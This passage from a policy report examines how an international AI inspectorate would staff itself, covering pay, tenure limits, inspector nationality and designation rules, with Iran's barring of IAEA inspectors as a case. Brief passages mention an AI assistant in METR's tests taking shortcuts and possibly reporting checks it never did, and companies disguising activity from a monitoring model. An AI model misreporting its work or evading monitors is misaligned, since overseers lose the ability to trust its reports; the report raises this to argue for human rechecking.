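The formula covers only people who visit buildings. An inspectorate would also have to test models, and that work grows with the number of frontier developers. There is no agreed list of these either. METR covered four in its report on frontier risk, and a list that included Chinese companies would be longer. If there were ten, each with a resident team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, the inspectorate would need 60 evaluators. Doubling the teams to twelve, to meet the criticism that six are too few, would require 60 more people with skills that are very hard to find.

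The analysts' workload would grow in proportion to the number of chips. At the failure rate that Meta recorded, four million chips would have about 1,920 hardware failures a day. About ten analysts could keep up if they reviewed one failure in ten for 15 minutes each, but reviewing every failure would take more than a hundred. The number needed would therefore depend on how well software could pick out the suspicious cases, and a state trying to hide something would study that software closely.

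The inspectorate would also need people it could send at short notice. The 60 false alarms a year in the earlier monitoring network example would occupy 24 inspectors, if each alarm took 20 person-days and each inspector spent 50 days a year in the field. But alarms do not arrive evenly, and a team already in another country cannot inspect a suspicious building within a day. A reserve like UNMOVIC's roster would cost less than keeping enough permanent staff for the busiest month, if governments and employers were willing to release the experts when the inspectorate needed them.

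Assuming 50 field days, a programme of six visits a year to 100 sites would need roughly 324 people, made up of 240 visiting inspectors, 60 evaluators and 24 people to handle false alarms. If the inspectorate had as many other employees per inspector as the IAEA, it would have slightly more than 1,000 staff. This may overstate the support staff needed, since resident evaluators do much of their own analysis, or understate it, since nuclear inspectors rely on laboratories that have existed for decades.

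The inspectorate would need more posts than the number of people it wants at work, because some posts would be vacant. Across the whole IAEA, 199 of 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant in June 2025, up from 144 two years earlier, because budget limits had delayed recruitment, according to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). At the same vacancy rate, an AI inspectorate would need about 1,200 posts to have 1,000 people at work.

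## Whether an international body could hire and keep AI experts

An inspectorate with the money for 1,000 staff would still have to persuade the right people to join. The IAEA reports that it received an average of 142 applicants for each professional vacancy between June 2023 and June 2025. But as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, arms control bodies recruit from fields that offer few private-sector jobs, and an AI inspectorate would compete with some of the richest companies in the world.

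### Which skills are scarce

Most of the inspectorate's work would not require someone who had built a frontier model. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Work | Who already does something similar | How hard to hire |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, tracing cables, checking power and cooling | Data-centre technicians, network engineers | Moderate, because companies are building so many data centres |
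| Comparing chip purchases and electricity bills with declared use | Forensic accountants, customs investigators | Easy |
| Interviewing staff | Detectives, former weapons inspectors | Easy, but they would need a technical partner |
| Protecting the inspectorate's own computers | Security engineers | Moderate to hard |
| Examining monitoring devices for hidden functions | Chip designers, hardware security researchers | Hard |
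| Testing models for dangerous or concealed abilities | Evaluators at AI companies, non-profits and government institutes | Very hard |
| Judging whether training records are genuine | Engineers who have run very large training jobs | Very hard |

The people in the last two rows mostly work for the companies that an inspectorate would inspect. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The other 30 percent would probably be enough to fill a few dozen posts, but new graduates lack the experience inspectors most need. Companies own nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, so hardly anyone at a university has run a training job on tens of thousands of chips. An inspector who has never watched such a job fail repeatedly might not notice that a company's records show suspiciously few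 failures.

One such person can support several colleagues. If one member of each four-person visiting team had these scarce skills, the 240 visiting inspectors estimated earlier would include 60 specialists. Adding the 60 resident evaluators would bring the total to about 120. The rest of the staff could come from larger professions.

### How large the pay gap is

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. They cite no source for either range, but an OPCW vacancy notice is consistent with the first. *Inspector (P-3)*, which closed in February 2026, listed estimated pay of $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year. P-3 is a middle professional grade on the UN scale. *Director, Verification (D-2)*, the OPCW's notice for the head of the division that assesses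 whether members are complying, listed about $191,000 a year. The OPCW reopened that vacancy in 2026 to widen the pool of candidates.

The range for engineers is harder to check because much of their pay is in shares, whose value can change quickly. Their pay can exceed $3 million. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Companies make offers like that to very few people, and an inspectorate could work without hiring them.

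If the two ranges are taken literally, an engineer earns between four and nearly forty times as much as an inspector. Tax narrows the gap a little, since international civil servants generally pay no national income tax on their salaries. An engineer who kept 60 percent of a $500,000 salary after tax would take home $300,000, nearly three times as much as the OPCW inspector.

An international body cannot easily close the rest of the gap. Under a principle dating from the League of Nations, the UN bases its pay on that of the best-paid national civil service, in practice the American one. This lets the UN compete with governments for staff, but AI inspectors would mostly be choosing between the inspectorate and a company.

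### What national institutes have managed

Judging by Britain's experience, pay seems to matter less than one would expect from these figures. The AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Its job advertisements that year offered up to £145,000, more than half of it as a technical allowance on top of the ordinary civil service salary. After tax, that leaves about £89,000, a little under $120,000 at 2025 exchange rates. The institute's best-paid recruits therefore took home only slightly more than a mid-grade OPCW inspector, yet it hired people who could have worked at the frontier companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

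The institute could also offer early access to unreleased models, research that staff could publish, and a job in London, where many AI researchers already live. An international inspectorate could match some of this, but it could not base everyone in London, and it would ask people to spend weeks at a time in remote data centres. Headcounts also do not show how long people stay, which matters more to an inspectorate that has to train them.

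The European Union's AI Office is the closest thing to an international AI regulator, since it serves 27 countries. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy officers as well as people who could test a model. It also buys expertise from outside organizations, including METR. An inspectorate could contract out testing in the same way if rival states accepted the contractors as neutral.

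The American institute, CAISI, shows how a change of government can unsettle a public employer. The Trump administration reorganised it, and Hatheway reports that people in the industry told The New York Times that officials had "sidelined" it. But in May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An international body's future would not depend on one election, but its staff would still have to worry about the budget.

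### Training people who were not inspectors before

Nobody has ever inspected AI under a treaty, so an inspectorate would have to train everyone it hired, including the experts. The OPCW faced much the same problem when it began. *The Future BTWC Organisation* (Feakes, 1999) describes the 20-week course that the OPCW gave 81 trainees in 1998, with practice at facilities in China, Italy, Romania and Spain. Feakes, who had worked at the OPCW for sixteen months, gives the average cost of training an inspector as about 97,560 Dutch guilders, which was roughly $49,000 at the time and would be about twice that in today's money.

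The $98,000 expense is modest if inspectors stay, since over seven years it comes to $14,000 a year. If an AI specialist left after two years, it would come to $49,000 a year, nearly half of an inspector's salary, and the specialist would have spent almost a fifth of that time on the course. High turnover would therefore hurt an inspectorate even if it could always fill vacant posts.

A course for AI inspectors would also need places to practise. Small test sites like Lucid Computing's could teach trainees to check monitoring devices, but would not prepare them to inspect a data centre with 100,000 chips. States or companies would have to lend a working data centre, as four countries lent the OPCW their facilities.

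The OPCW's inspector vacancy closed in February 2026, with an expected start date in mid-August. A model tester hired at that pace might start work after a new generation of models has been released, and would then have to take the course. Candidates for the OPCW post normally need an advanced degree and five years' experience, but munitions specialists without a degree can qualify with certified training and at least eleven years' relevant experience. An AI inspectorate would benefit from similar flexibility, especially when hiring people who install and repair data-centre equipment.

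Sixteen member states have agreements to send the IAEA junior professional officers, and they paid for 57 of them in the two years to June 2025. That month the agency also had 280 consultants, whom it hires for specific, time-limited tasks. It has tightened their contracts to deal with conflicts of interest, including possible commercial advantage. An AI inspectorate could use consultants to get rare skills quickly, but the same conflicts would be much harder to avoid.

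### The OPCW's seven-year limit

OPCW members decided in July 1999 that professional staff should normally serve for no more than seven years. The limit removes even people who would have liked to stay, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues call the resulting loss of expertise a brain drain.

The OPCW's decisions contain little explanation of why its members wanted the tenure limit. OPCW (2003), the decision that put it into effect, calls the OPCW a "non-career organisation" without elaborating. One likely reason is that regular departures free up jobs for nationals of countries that have few. Gordon and Ward Neiman (2023), in *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*, describe talks in which most delegations supported modest changes, but some opposed rehiring former staff because it might further disadvantage under-represented regions. A limit also prevents officials from becoming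 entrenched and, at least in theory, brings in people with newer knowledge.

Members then argued about when the seven years should begin. In a speech published as *32nd Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (Javits, 2003), the American ambassador, Eric Javits, warned that counting from July 1997 would seriously disrupt the organisation, sharply raise members' contributions and provoke complaints to the International Labour Organization. He said counting from March 2003 would only postpone the crisis. The United States favoured July 1999. Members eventually set average turnover at a seventh of the staff each year and let the Director-General make exceptions until 2009.

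Those exceptions outlasted their deadline. The OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) extended them to 2012, and OPCW (2011) extended them to 2016. From 2014, members also repeatedly allowed the organisation to rehire former inspectors. Between 2003 and 2025 they created, extended or renewed exceptions to the limit at least ten times.

The most recent changes loosen the policy the most. OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the policy might be limiting the organisation's ability to do its job, and allowed up to ten people to extend their service by one year at a time, for up to three years in all. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) let former inspectors return for up to three years if nobody else was qualified, as long as they filled no more than a fifth of inspector posts. Members were due to review that arrangement in 2026. Under OPCW (2025), former staff can apply to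 return for another seven years, normally after a break of at least three. They can return this way only once, and no more than 20 can hold such posts at a time.

The clearest evidence of the damage is in the 2024 decision. In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the end of their terms, 21 of them team leaders. The junior inspectors who might have replaced them had less experience than usual because of the pandemic. If the inspectorate had about 100 people, the size that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for 2026, about 14 would have left each year at a steady turnover of a seventh.

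*Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (2017), a report from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, warned that constant turnover made it harder for the OPCW to keep up with advances in chemistry. The International Renewable Energy Agency also limits staff tenure, and its *Staff Tenure Policy* described the agency as "very vulnerable to losing valuable institutional knowledge and competent personnel". None of the documents identifies an inspection that failed because an experienced person had left.

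The IAEA also uses fixed-term contracts and has a rotation policy, but its limits seem to force out fewer people. Of its 1,136 regular professional staff in June 2025, it expected 277 to reach retirement age within seven years, and only 83 were already on a final contract. These two groups would account for about 51 departures a year. But 249 people had left in the previous two years, or about 125 a year, so most probably left for other reasons, such as a better job or a contract that the agency did not renew. Abolishing a limit on service would not keep staff who want to leave for a better job.

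If an AI inspectorate hired its first 240 inspectors in one year and gave them all a seven-year limit, it would lose them all in the same year. Giving them terms of different lengths would spread the departures out, to about 34 a year.

It might also make sense to set different term limits for different jobs. An inspector who checks seals and follows cables gets better with practice and has little reason to leave after seven years. A model tester's knowledge could be out of date within two years unless the inspectorate gave them time and computing power to keep up. Regular turnover among testers would bring in people who had recently worked on frontier systems, but it would also regularly send former inspectors back to the companies with a good idea of what the inspectorate looks for.

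### Paying more, or offering better work

The simplest remedy is a special pay scale. Paying 120 specialists $500,000 each instead of $105,000 would cost an extra $47 million a year, about the price of 1,600 Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each. That is a small sum compared with what states would be asking companies to give up.

The objections would mostly come from the organisation's staff and member governments. A tester on $500,000 would earn more than two and a half times the salary of the OPCW's director of verification, and experienced inspectors on ordinary pay might reasonably resent it. Governments that refused the IAEA an adjustment for inflation might also balk at paying an international official more than their own ministers. An allowance like the British one would be easier to defend. Raising the specialists' pay to $250,000 would cost about $17 million a year. Some candidates would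 still turn it down, but the British institute's record suggests that others would accept.

Interesting work may be a better way to attract and keep experts. But if model testers spent a third of their time on research, the inspectorate would need 90 of them to do the inspection work of 60. It would also have to buy or borrow computing power, and borrowing it from AI companies, as METR does, would make the inspectorate depend on the companies it inspected. Hatheway wants a network of independent research institutes, with their own computing resources and stable funding, to test models and publish the results. An inspectorate could also recruit from these institutes, not only from AI companies.

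However, researchers expect to publish, and much of what they learned on inspections would be secret. The inspectorate could let them publish new testing methods without disclosing where they had used them, but even that would reveal something about the tests to anyone trying to cheat.

AI tools could help a small number of experts do more work. They could search computer logs, compare declarations with shipping records, translate documents and write routine tests. Analysts would benefit most, because they would otherwise spend their time on ordinary hardware failures. But the strongest tools would come from companies under inspection. A company that knew which model was reading its logs could test ways to disguise its activity until one worked. An inspectorate could run models with published weights on its own computers, which would keep the logs confidential but might mean using weaker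 models.

AI tools would need supervision too. An assistant that took shortcuts, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, could easily report that it had checked a file it never opened, so experts would have to recheck a sample of its work by hand. The tools would therefore reduce the need for analysts more than the need for experts, whom an inspectorate would struggle to hire.

### Borrowing experts from companies

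Companies could lend the inspectorate engineers for six months or a year. This would give it people with current knowledge, and it might not have to pay them, but of the possible remedies this is the most likely to discredit the inspectorate.

If the inspectorate borrowed an engineer from OpenAI who still owned shares in the company, it could not credibly send that engineer to inspect OpenAI. Anthropic would have good reason to object to the engineer too, since a competitor's employee would see its secrets. A Chinese developer would object to an engineer from either American company, on national security as well as commercial grounds.

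Engineers on loan would be more useful away from inspections. They could teach new inspectors what a normal training run looks like, or prepare false records for trainees to find. Clingendael similarly suggested that chemical companies could help the OPCW design its procedures, as long as they stayed out of verification. For AI, even that carries a risk, since an engineer who helped to write a test would know how to beat it after returning to their employer. The inspectorate would have to limit borrowed staff to general methods and choose the actual tests after they had left.

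A reserve list like UNMOVIC's would be safer if it consisted mainly of academics, retired engineers and staff of national institutes. Giving 100 reservists the same 20-week course as the OPCW's trainees would take 2,000 weeks of their time, or about 40 people's work for a year, before any of them went on a mission. Two weeks of refresher training a year for each reservist would take the equivalent of another four people working full time.

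Training people from other fields would avoid most of these conflicts. A network engineer from a telephone company has no ties to OpenAI or DeepSeek. The engineer could probably learn to inspect a gateway and recognise a suspicious cable in twenty weeks. Learning to judge whether a model was hiding an ability would take much longer, mostly spent working beside an experienced tester, who would get less done in the meantime. The training would also make the engineer more valuable to AI companies, so an inspectorate that relied on retraining would have to accept losing some of its trainees to them.

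### Rules on coming from industry and going back

Any inspectorate that wanted people who understood frontier AI would end up hiring some from frontier companies. Refusing anyone who had worked for one in the previous two years would exclude most of the people who knew how companies had trained the latest models. A narrower rule would bar recruits from inspecting a former employer for, say, three years, and make them sell any shares in AI companies before they started. If there were ten frontier developers, a recruit who had worked for one could still inspect the other nine. The sale of shares might be the harder condition to enforce, because employees of private companies often cannot sell when they like. The inspectorate might need an independent trustee to hold their shares.

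The rules for staff who leave matter even more, because an inspector hoping for a job at a company might go easy on it. Under American law, a senior bank examiner who has recently been responsible for a bank cannot accept pay from it for a year after leaving the regulator. An AI inspectorate could apply the same rule to any company that an inspector had visited, and bar former inspectors for longer from work on detecting or evading its checks.

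A year is a long time to be away from frontier AI, and some people would refuse to join if they had to wait that long after leaving. The inspectorate could pay them during that year. If its 120 specialists stayed for three years on average, about 40 would leave each year, and paying them for the extra year would cost $4.2 million annually at $105,000 each, or $20 million at $500,000 each. Some could spend the year training their successors, which would also reduce the loss of knowledge.

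Rules that bar former evaluators only from joining companies that hosted them suit a body that inspects many companies in many countries. An evaluator who spent three years inside one company would have few other former hosts to avoid, but would know its staff well and might find it natural to join them. An inspectorate could prevent this by moving resident evaluators to another company every year or so, though each would then have to learn new systems from scratch.

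A waiting period would be difficult to enforce abroad. A bank examiner who breaks the American rule is subject to American law, whereas an international inspector might go home to a country whose government wanted its leading laboratory to employ someone who knew how the inspections worked. The inspectorate could withhold part of a departing inspector's pay until the year was over, but a company offering several million dollars could easily make up the difference. The treaty would therefore have to require member states to stop their companies from hiring inspectors too soon, and inspectors would have to check the companies' staff lists as well as their chips.

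## Which nationalities may inspect, and when a state can refuse an inspector

Even after hiring all 120 of its specialists, an inspectorate might be unable to send them where it needed them, because governments care which country an inspector comes from and arms control agreements usually let them reject inspectors. An AI treaty would have to settle both what mix of nationalities the inspectorate employs and whether a state may reject a particular inspector, since the right mix does not guarantee access. The IAEA employs more Americans than any other nationality, yet its team for Iran had none in 2023.

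### Balancing the staff

The basic rule, in Article 101 of the UN Charter, is that the UN must above all hire people of the highest efficiency, competence and integrity, with "due regard" to recruiting them from as many parts of the world as possible. The IAEA's Statute has the same order of priorities but adds that the agency should consider how much each member contributes. The Chemical Weapons Convention follows the Charter and adds that only citizens of member states may work for the OPCW as inspectors or in other professional and clerical jobs.

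That last condition could do harm in an AI treaty. Taiwan is not a UN member and might be unable to join the treaty, so a similar rule could exclude Taiwanese engineers, who know more than almost anyone about how advanced AI chips are made.

None of the three texts sets a quota by nationality, but governments watch how many staff come from each country, and the IAEA reports the figures every two years. The latest, from June 2025, cover 1,136 professional staff in regular posts, only some of whom are inspectors.

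| Nationality | Professional staff | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 98 | 8.6% |
| France | 69 | 6.1% |
| Austria | 62 | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 5.4% |
| Italy | 44 | 3.9% |
| Russia | 44 | 3.9% |
| China | 39 | 3.4% |
| India | 37 | 3.3% |
| Japan | 21 | 1.8% |
| Iran | 7 | 0.6% |
| Israel | 1 | 0.1% |

Austria probably ranks high because the IAEA's headquarters are in Vienna. Western Europeans held a third of the posts, and 72 of the 180 member states held none. The IAEA compares each region's staff with the region's share of the regular budget. By that measure, the Far East was short by 52 people and North America by 31, even though Americans were the largest national group.

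Even a strong preference for neglected countries would correct such gaps only slowly, because the agency made just 175 appointments to regular posts in two years. It received applications from 173 member states, but about 90 percent of those from developing countries came from 44 of the 122 developing members. Its recruiting missions usually need a member state to invite and fund them, which favours governments that can afford to host. Only five of the fifteen countries it visited, in person or online, were under-represented.

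If an AI inspectorate hired its 120 specialists in the same national proportions as the IAEA, about ten would be American and four Chinese. Neither government could dominate the inspectorate, but it would have to recruit the other 106 from countries with far fewer frontier developers, or none. If it put competence first, as the Charter requires, it would probably begin with many more Americans, and other governments would have grounds to complain.

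Balancing nationalities on each visiting team would be easier than balancing them across the whole staff, because the team members without the rarest skills could come from countries with no frontier laboratory.

### How designation works

Designation is the procedure by which a state accepts or rejects a named inspector before that person may inspect there. At the IAEA, once the board has approved someone as an inspector, the Director General writes to the state with the person's name, nationality, qualifications and grade. Paragraph 85 of INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model for safeguards agreements with states without nuclear weapons, gives the state 30 days to reply. The Director General can designate the inspector only if the state accepts.

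Under paragraph 9 of the model, a state may object when the agency proposes an inspector or at any time afterwards, and it does not have to give a reason. The agency must then propose somebody else. If a state refuses so often that it impedes inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the board "with a view to appropriate action", which the model does not define.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that agree to it. Article 11 made it harder for a state to obstruct the agency by doing nothing. An inspector's designation takes effect unless the state rejects it within three months, though the state can still have it withdrawn later. Under Article 12, the state must issue any visa the inspector needs within a month of a request, and the visa must allow repeated visits for at least a year.

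Under Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, the OPCW sends member states a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities, ranks and qualifications. Everyone on the list may inspect a member state unless that state objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging it. A state may also object later, but that objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has given notice of an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from the team. If objections leave too few inspectors, the Director-General takes the problem to the Executive Council, a committee of member states.

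These details would matter for AI because a training run can be short. If an AI inspectorate worked under the 1972 rules, a state could delay it by rejecting a proposed model tester on the thirtieth day and doing the same to two replacements. The 90-day delay would give a laboratory time to finish the five-week run in the Shanghai example twice. The IAEA reduces this risk by having many inspectors accepted long before it needs them. An AI inspectorate could do the same with people who count chips, but it might have only a handful of testers who understood a new kind of model.

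Once a state has accepted a group of inspectors, the OPCW's rules protect an inspection better. After receiving notice of an inspection, the state cannot object to a team member, even if that person is the only one who knows where to look. It can still object to the whole group when no inspection is pending.

For challenge inspections, Part X of the same annex bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the team. The accuser may ask to send an observer, and if the accused state refuses, the OPCW records the refusal in its final report. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rule is untested. In AI, it would exclude the most qualified people from the most serious cases. If the United States accused China of a secret training run, neither American nor Chinese nationals could serve on the team.

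### What Iran did with the right to refuse

Iran has shown how much a state can do within these rules. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions on it, Iran objected to 38 inspectors. In 2010 it barred two more, accusing them of filing a false report. The most damaging refusal came in September 2023, when Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors who had worked there for years.

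The IAEA has not disclosed how many inspectors Iran barred. Iranian media and a Western diplomat both put the number at eight, all from France and Germany, according to AFP's *US, France, UK, Germany urge Iran to reverse bar on nuclear inspectors* (2023). A diplomat quoted by Dawn (2023) said Iran had removed every French and German member of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons.

Iran's foreign ministry called the exclusion retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Iran was punishing the four governments by excluding inspectors, but the team had no American or British members, so the inspectors it removed were French and German.

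Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that the agency had lost about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran, people with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". If that third was eight people, the core group had about 24. Grossi acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted Iran's decision, but called the decision unprecedented. Iran had refused far more people in 2007, so "unprecedented" describes its choice of inspectors better than the number it refused.

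Iran still accepted more than 100 inspectors, according to a Reuters report republished by VOA as *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* (2023). But one diplomat told Reuters that only one enrichment expert remained on the team. Another guessed that fewer than five others with the necessary knowledge were available, because the few countries that have such people are reluctant to release them. Both diplomats were unnamed, but their estimates are consistent with Grossi's complaint.

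The same report says that in January 2023 an experienced Russian inspector noticed that Iran had made a subtle but substantial change to a cascade, a group of linked centrifuges, without reporting it to the IAEA. The change had raised enrichment to 83.7 percent, not far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. Later that year, shortly before it removed the eight, Iran withdrew this inspector's designation as well.

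The board's response shows how weak the remedy is. On 5 June 2024, nearly nine months after the decision, it called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals. The next day Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wrote to Grossi that Iran's position "will remain as it is", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024). In September Grossi told Reuters that "this ship has sailed", as quoted in *Return of barred inspectors to Iran unlikely* (2024).

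In November 2024 Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, and Grossi welcomed the offer in a statement to the IAEA board. But Britain, France, Germany and the United States noted in the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran quad statement to the IAEA Board* (2024) that Iran had still not reinstated the inspectors it had removed. Accepting all four would have replaced only half of the inspectors the agency reportedly lost in that round of removals.

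After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from Iran for their safety. A law that Iran's president signed that July bans inspectors from nuclear sites unless the country's Supreme National Security Council approves, according to NEI Magazine. Iran readmitted inspectors to some undamaged facilities that autumn and refused them at others. In September, the agency gave notice of inspections at four facilities in Tehran and seven more inspections in Isfahan, but Iran at first allowed it into only one research reactor, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

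War halted the agency's work again in February 2026. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant that June, but their return covered only three of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran has declared. The agency could not establish where Iran's enriched uranium was. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) does not mention the inspectors barred in 2023, whose return would have made little difference by then.

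In September 2026 Iran was still calling routine inspections "materially impracticable" while it was under attack (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026). An Iranian nuclear official said enemies wanted information they could use for further attacks (Anews, *Iran nuclear agency spokesman says Tehran has 'no trust' in IAEA chief*, 2026). On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

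Better rules on designation could have protected the enrichment experts in 2023, but they could not have prevented the later closure. Once Iran's security council had to approve access, Iran could keep inspectors out without objecting to anyone by name.

The country that hosts an inspectorate has a similar power over the people who need to visit it. In the same interview, the Iranian official said that Austria gave Eslami a visa for the IAEA's general conference and then, under American pressure, signalled that he should not come. If an AI inspectorate had its headquarters in the United States or China, the host could bypass the treaty's procedure for refusing inspectors by making it hard for the other country's nationals to work there. A neutral host would be safer, although Iran evidently doubts Austria's neutrality.

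### Two countries that inspect only each other

Argentina and Brazil took the opposite approach to nationality by having each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear facilities. In 1991 they set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro, to run the inspections. Each government supplies about half of a pool of roughly 100 inspectors. Most have regular jobs in their own country's nuclear institutions and work for ABACC when it calls on them. A small permanent secretariat plans the inspections and evaluates the results.

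An inspector from the neighbouring country has a motive to look hard and usually knows the technology well. The main danger is that the two governments could agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA therefore inspects the same facilities under a separate agreement that includes both countries and ABACC, so other states do not have to rely on either neighbour's word about the other.

ABACC is an attractive model for the United States and China, but Argentina and Brazil had built much of the necessary trust before they founded it. Both had returned to civilian government, and in 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's secretly built enrichment plants. Their programmes were also fairly similar in size, so neither had a large lead to protect. American and Chinese leaders have not toured each other's most advanced AI laboratories, and each country would fear revealing more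 than it learned.

### Keeping foreigners out without refusing anyone

A government can also control who has access to an AI model itself. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reuters' *Anthropic halts foreign access to advanced AI models on US govt's directive* (2026) reported that officials cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials were concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

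The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not reliably check every user's citizenship. American export controls had for years concentrated on chips and chipmaking tools, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* pointed out, but this order restricted access by citizenship.

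A similar order would stop an international inspectorate from doing its work, even if no state formally refused an inspector. If its staff had the IAEA's mix of nationalities, more than nine in ten could not lawfully use the model they had come to test. China would then have to rely on what American inspectors told it. The company could not obey both the treaty and American law, and would almost certainly obey the government that could prosecute it. Each member would therefore need to exempt inspectors from its export controls by law before inspections began. An exemption that officials could suspend in an emergency would be of little use, since they would probably suspend it when a new model alarmed them, just when other states most wanted to test it.

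Even Britain, one of Washington's closest allies, can easily lose access to American AI models. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities considered them secure. Anthropic then stopped Britain's AI Security Institute from reviewing Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

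The block did not last long. On 11 October Reuters relayed a Telegraph report that Washington had reversed its request (Rozen, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the institute would again be able to test models before release. Asked how durable the arrangement was, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

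Britain had no treaty right to the models, so the US government broke no international obligation by asking companies to withhold them. A treaty would make such a request a violation, and other members could object. But Narayan recovered Britain's access by lobbying a friendly government, and a Chinese official would have had much less chance of success.

### If two rivals reject each other's nationals

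An example shows how refusals could affect the supply of skills. Suppose an inspectorate had 120 specialists: 60 Americans, 24 Chinese, 20 people from countries allied with the United States, 4 from countries close to China and 12 from countries close to neither. Suppose too that the work required 48 specialists in the United States, 48 in China and 24 elsewhere, and that nobody inspected their own country. The inspectorate would have exactly enough specialists.

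| What the two governments accept | Specialists eligible to work in the United States | Specialists eligible to work in China | Of the 96 posts in the two countries, how many could it fill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each accepts the other's nationals | 60 | 96 | 96 |
| Each rejects the other's nationals | 36 | 36 (the same people) | 36 |
| Each also rejects nationals of countries close to the other | 32 | 16 | 36 |

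If the United States and China accepted each other's nationals, the inspectorate could send 48 Americans to China, and 24 Chinese and 24 third-country specialists to the United States. If they did not, the 36 third-country specialists would have to do the work of 96 people in the two countries. The 84 Americans and Chinese could work only in other countries, which would have 24 posts, so at least 60 of the best-qualified people would have nothing to inspect.

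Rejecting allies as well, as Iran rejected French and German inspectors, would leave the total unchanged but make the distribution worse. China would admit at most 16 specialists for 48 posts. If all 12 specialists from countries close to neither side went to China, the United States would have 20. The inspectorate could then still count chips at every site but could not examine most of the models.

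If the United States and China rejected each other's inspectors, hiring more Americans or Chinese would not help. The inspectorate had 36 specialists from third countries and would need 60 more to fill all 96 posts. It would have to train many of them itself, and few third countries have frontier laboratories where they could learn.

Deciding who counts as a rival's national would also cause arguments. Many researchers in American laboratories grew up in China. If one of them became an American citizen, Beijing might reject them as an American, while Washington might hesitate to nominate them as an inspector. The inspectorate would then lose some of the people best able to read a Chinese company's records and question its engineers in their own language.

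### Limits on the right to refuse

States could borrow the more useful parts of the older agreements, so that silence counts as acceptance, objections take effect only after a delay and nobody can change a team once an inspection has been announced. But the OPCW's test of whether enough inspectors remain could miss a loss of expertise. Iran removed almost all the enrichment experts from a team of more than 100, and a simple count would still have shown a large team.

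An AI treaty could set a separate minimum number of accepted inspectors for each scarce skill. For example, each member might have to keep at least six accepted model testers and four hardware security engineers, from at least three countries. If refusing an inspector would take a member below either number, the refusal would have no effect until the member had accepted a replacement. Governments could then turn away an individual they distrusted, but could not reject everyone who understood the technology.

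The state would still need a reason to obey. One option is to adapt the rule in MIRI's draft treaty that operators must switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. A government that refused too many testers would then have to pause the training runs it would not let them examine. That would be a stronger deterrent than a board resolution.

Governments would object that the inspectorate could force a pause by proposing only people it knew they would reject. They could guard against that by agreeing on the list of specialists before the treaty took effect, and by letting an arbitrator decide whether later nominees were reasonable replacements. The United States and China would probably still refuse to give up the right to exclude a particular person. They might be more willing to exchange fixed numbers of inspectors, as Argentina and Brazil do, because each would expect the other to respond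 to a refusal by refusing an inspector in return.

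## How UNSCOM became entangled with national intelligence services

Governments want the right to refuse inspectors partly because an inspector might be a spy. Iraq had no such right under UNSCOM, which chose its own inspectors. Iraqi officials complained from 1991 that Americans were using the commission for espionage, and by March 1999 there was strong evidence that some of them had done so.

### Why UNSCOM borrowed its experts

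UNSCOM began in 1991 without staff of its own, and few people expected it to last long. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led it until 1997, assumed that Iraq would give up its weapons in return for permission to sell oil again. Ekéus (2000) recalled that he hurried to start because he thought each day of delay would cost Iraq $30 million.

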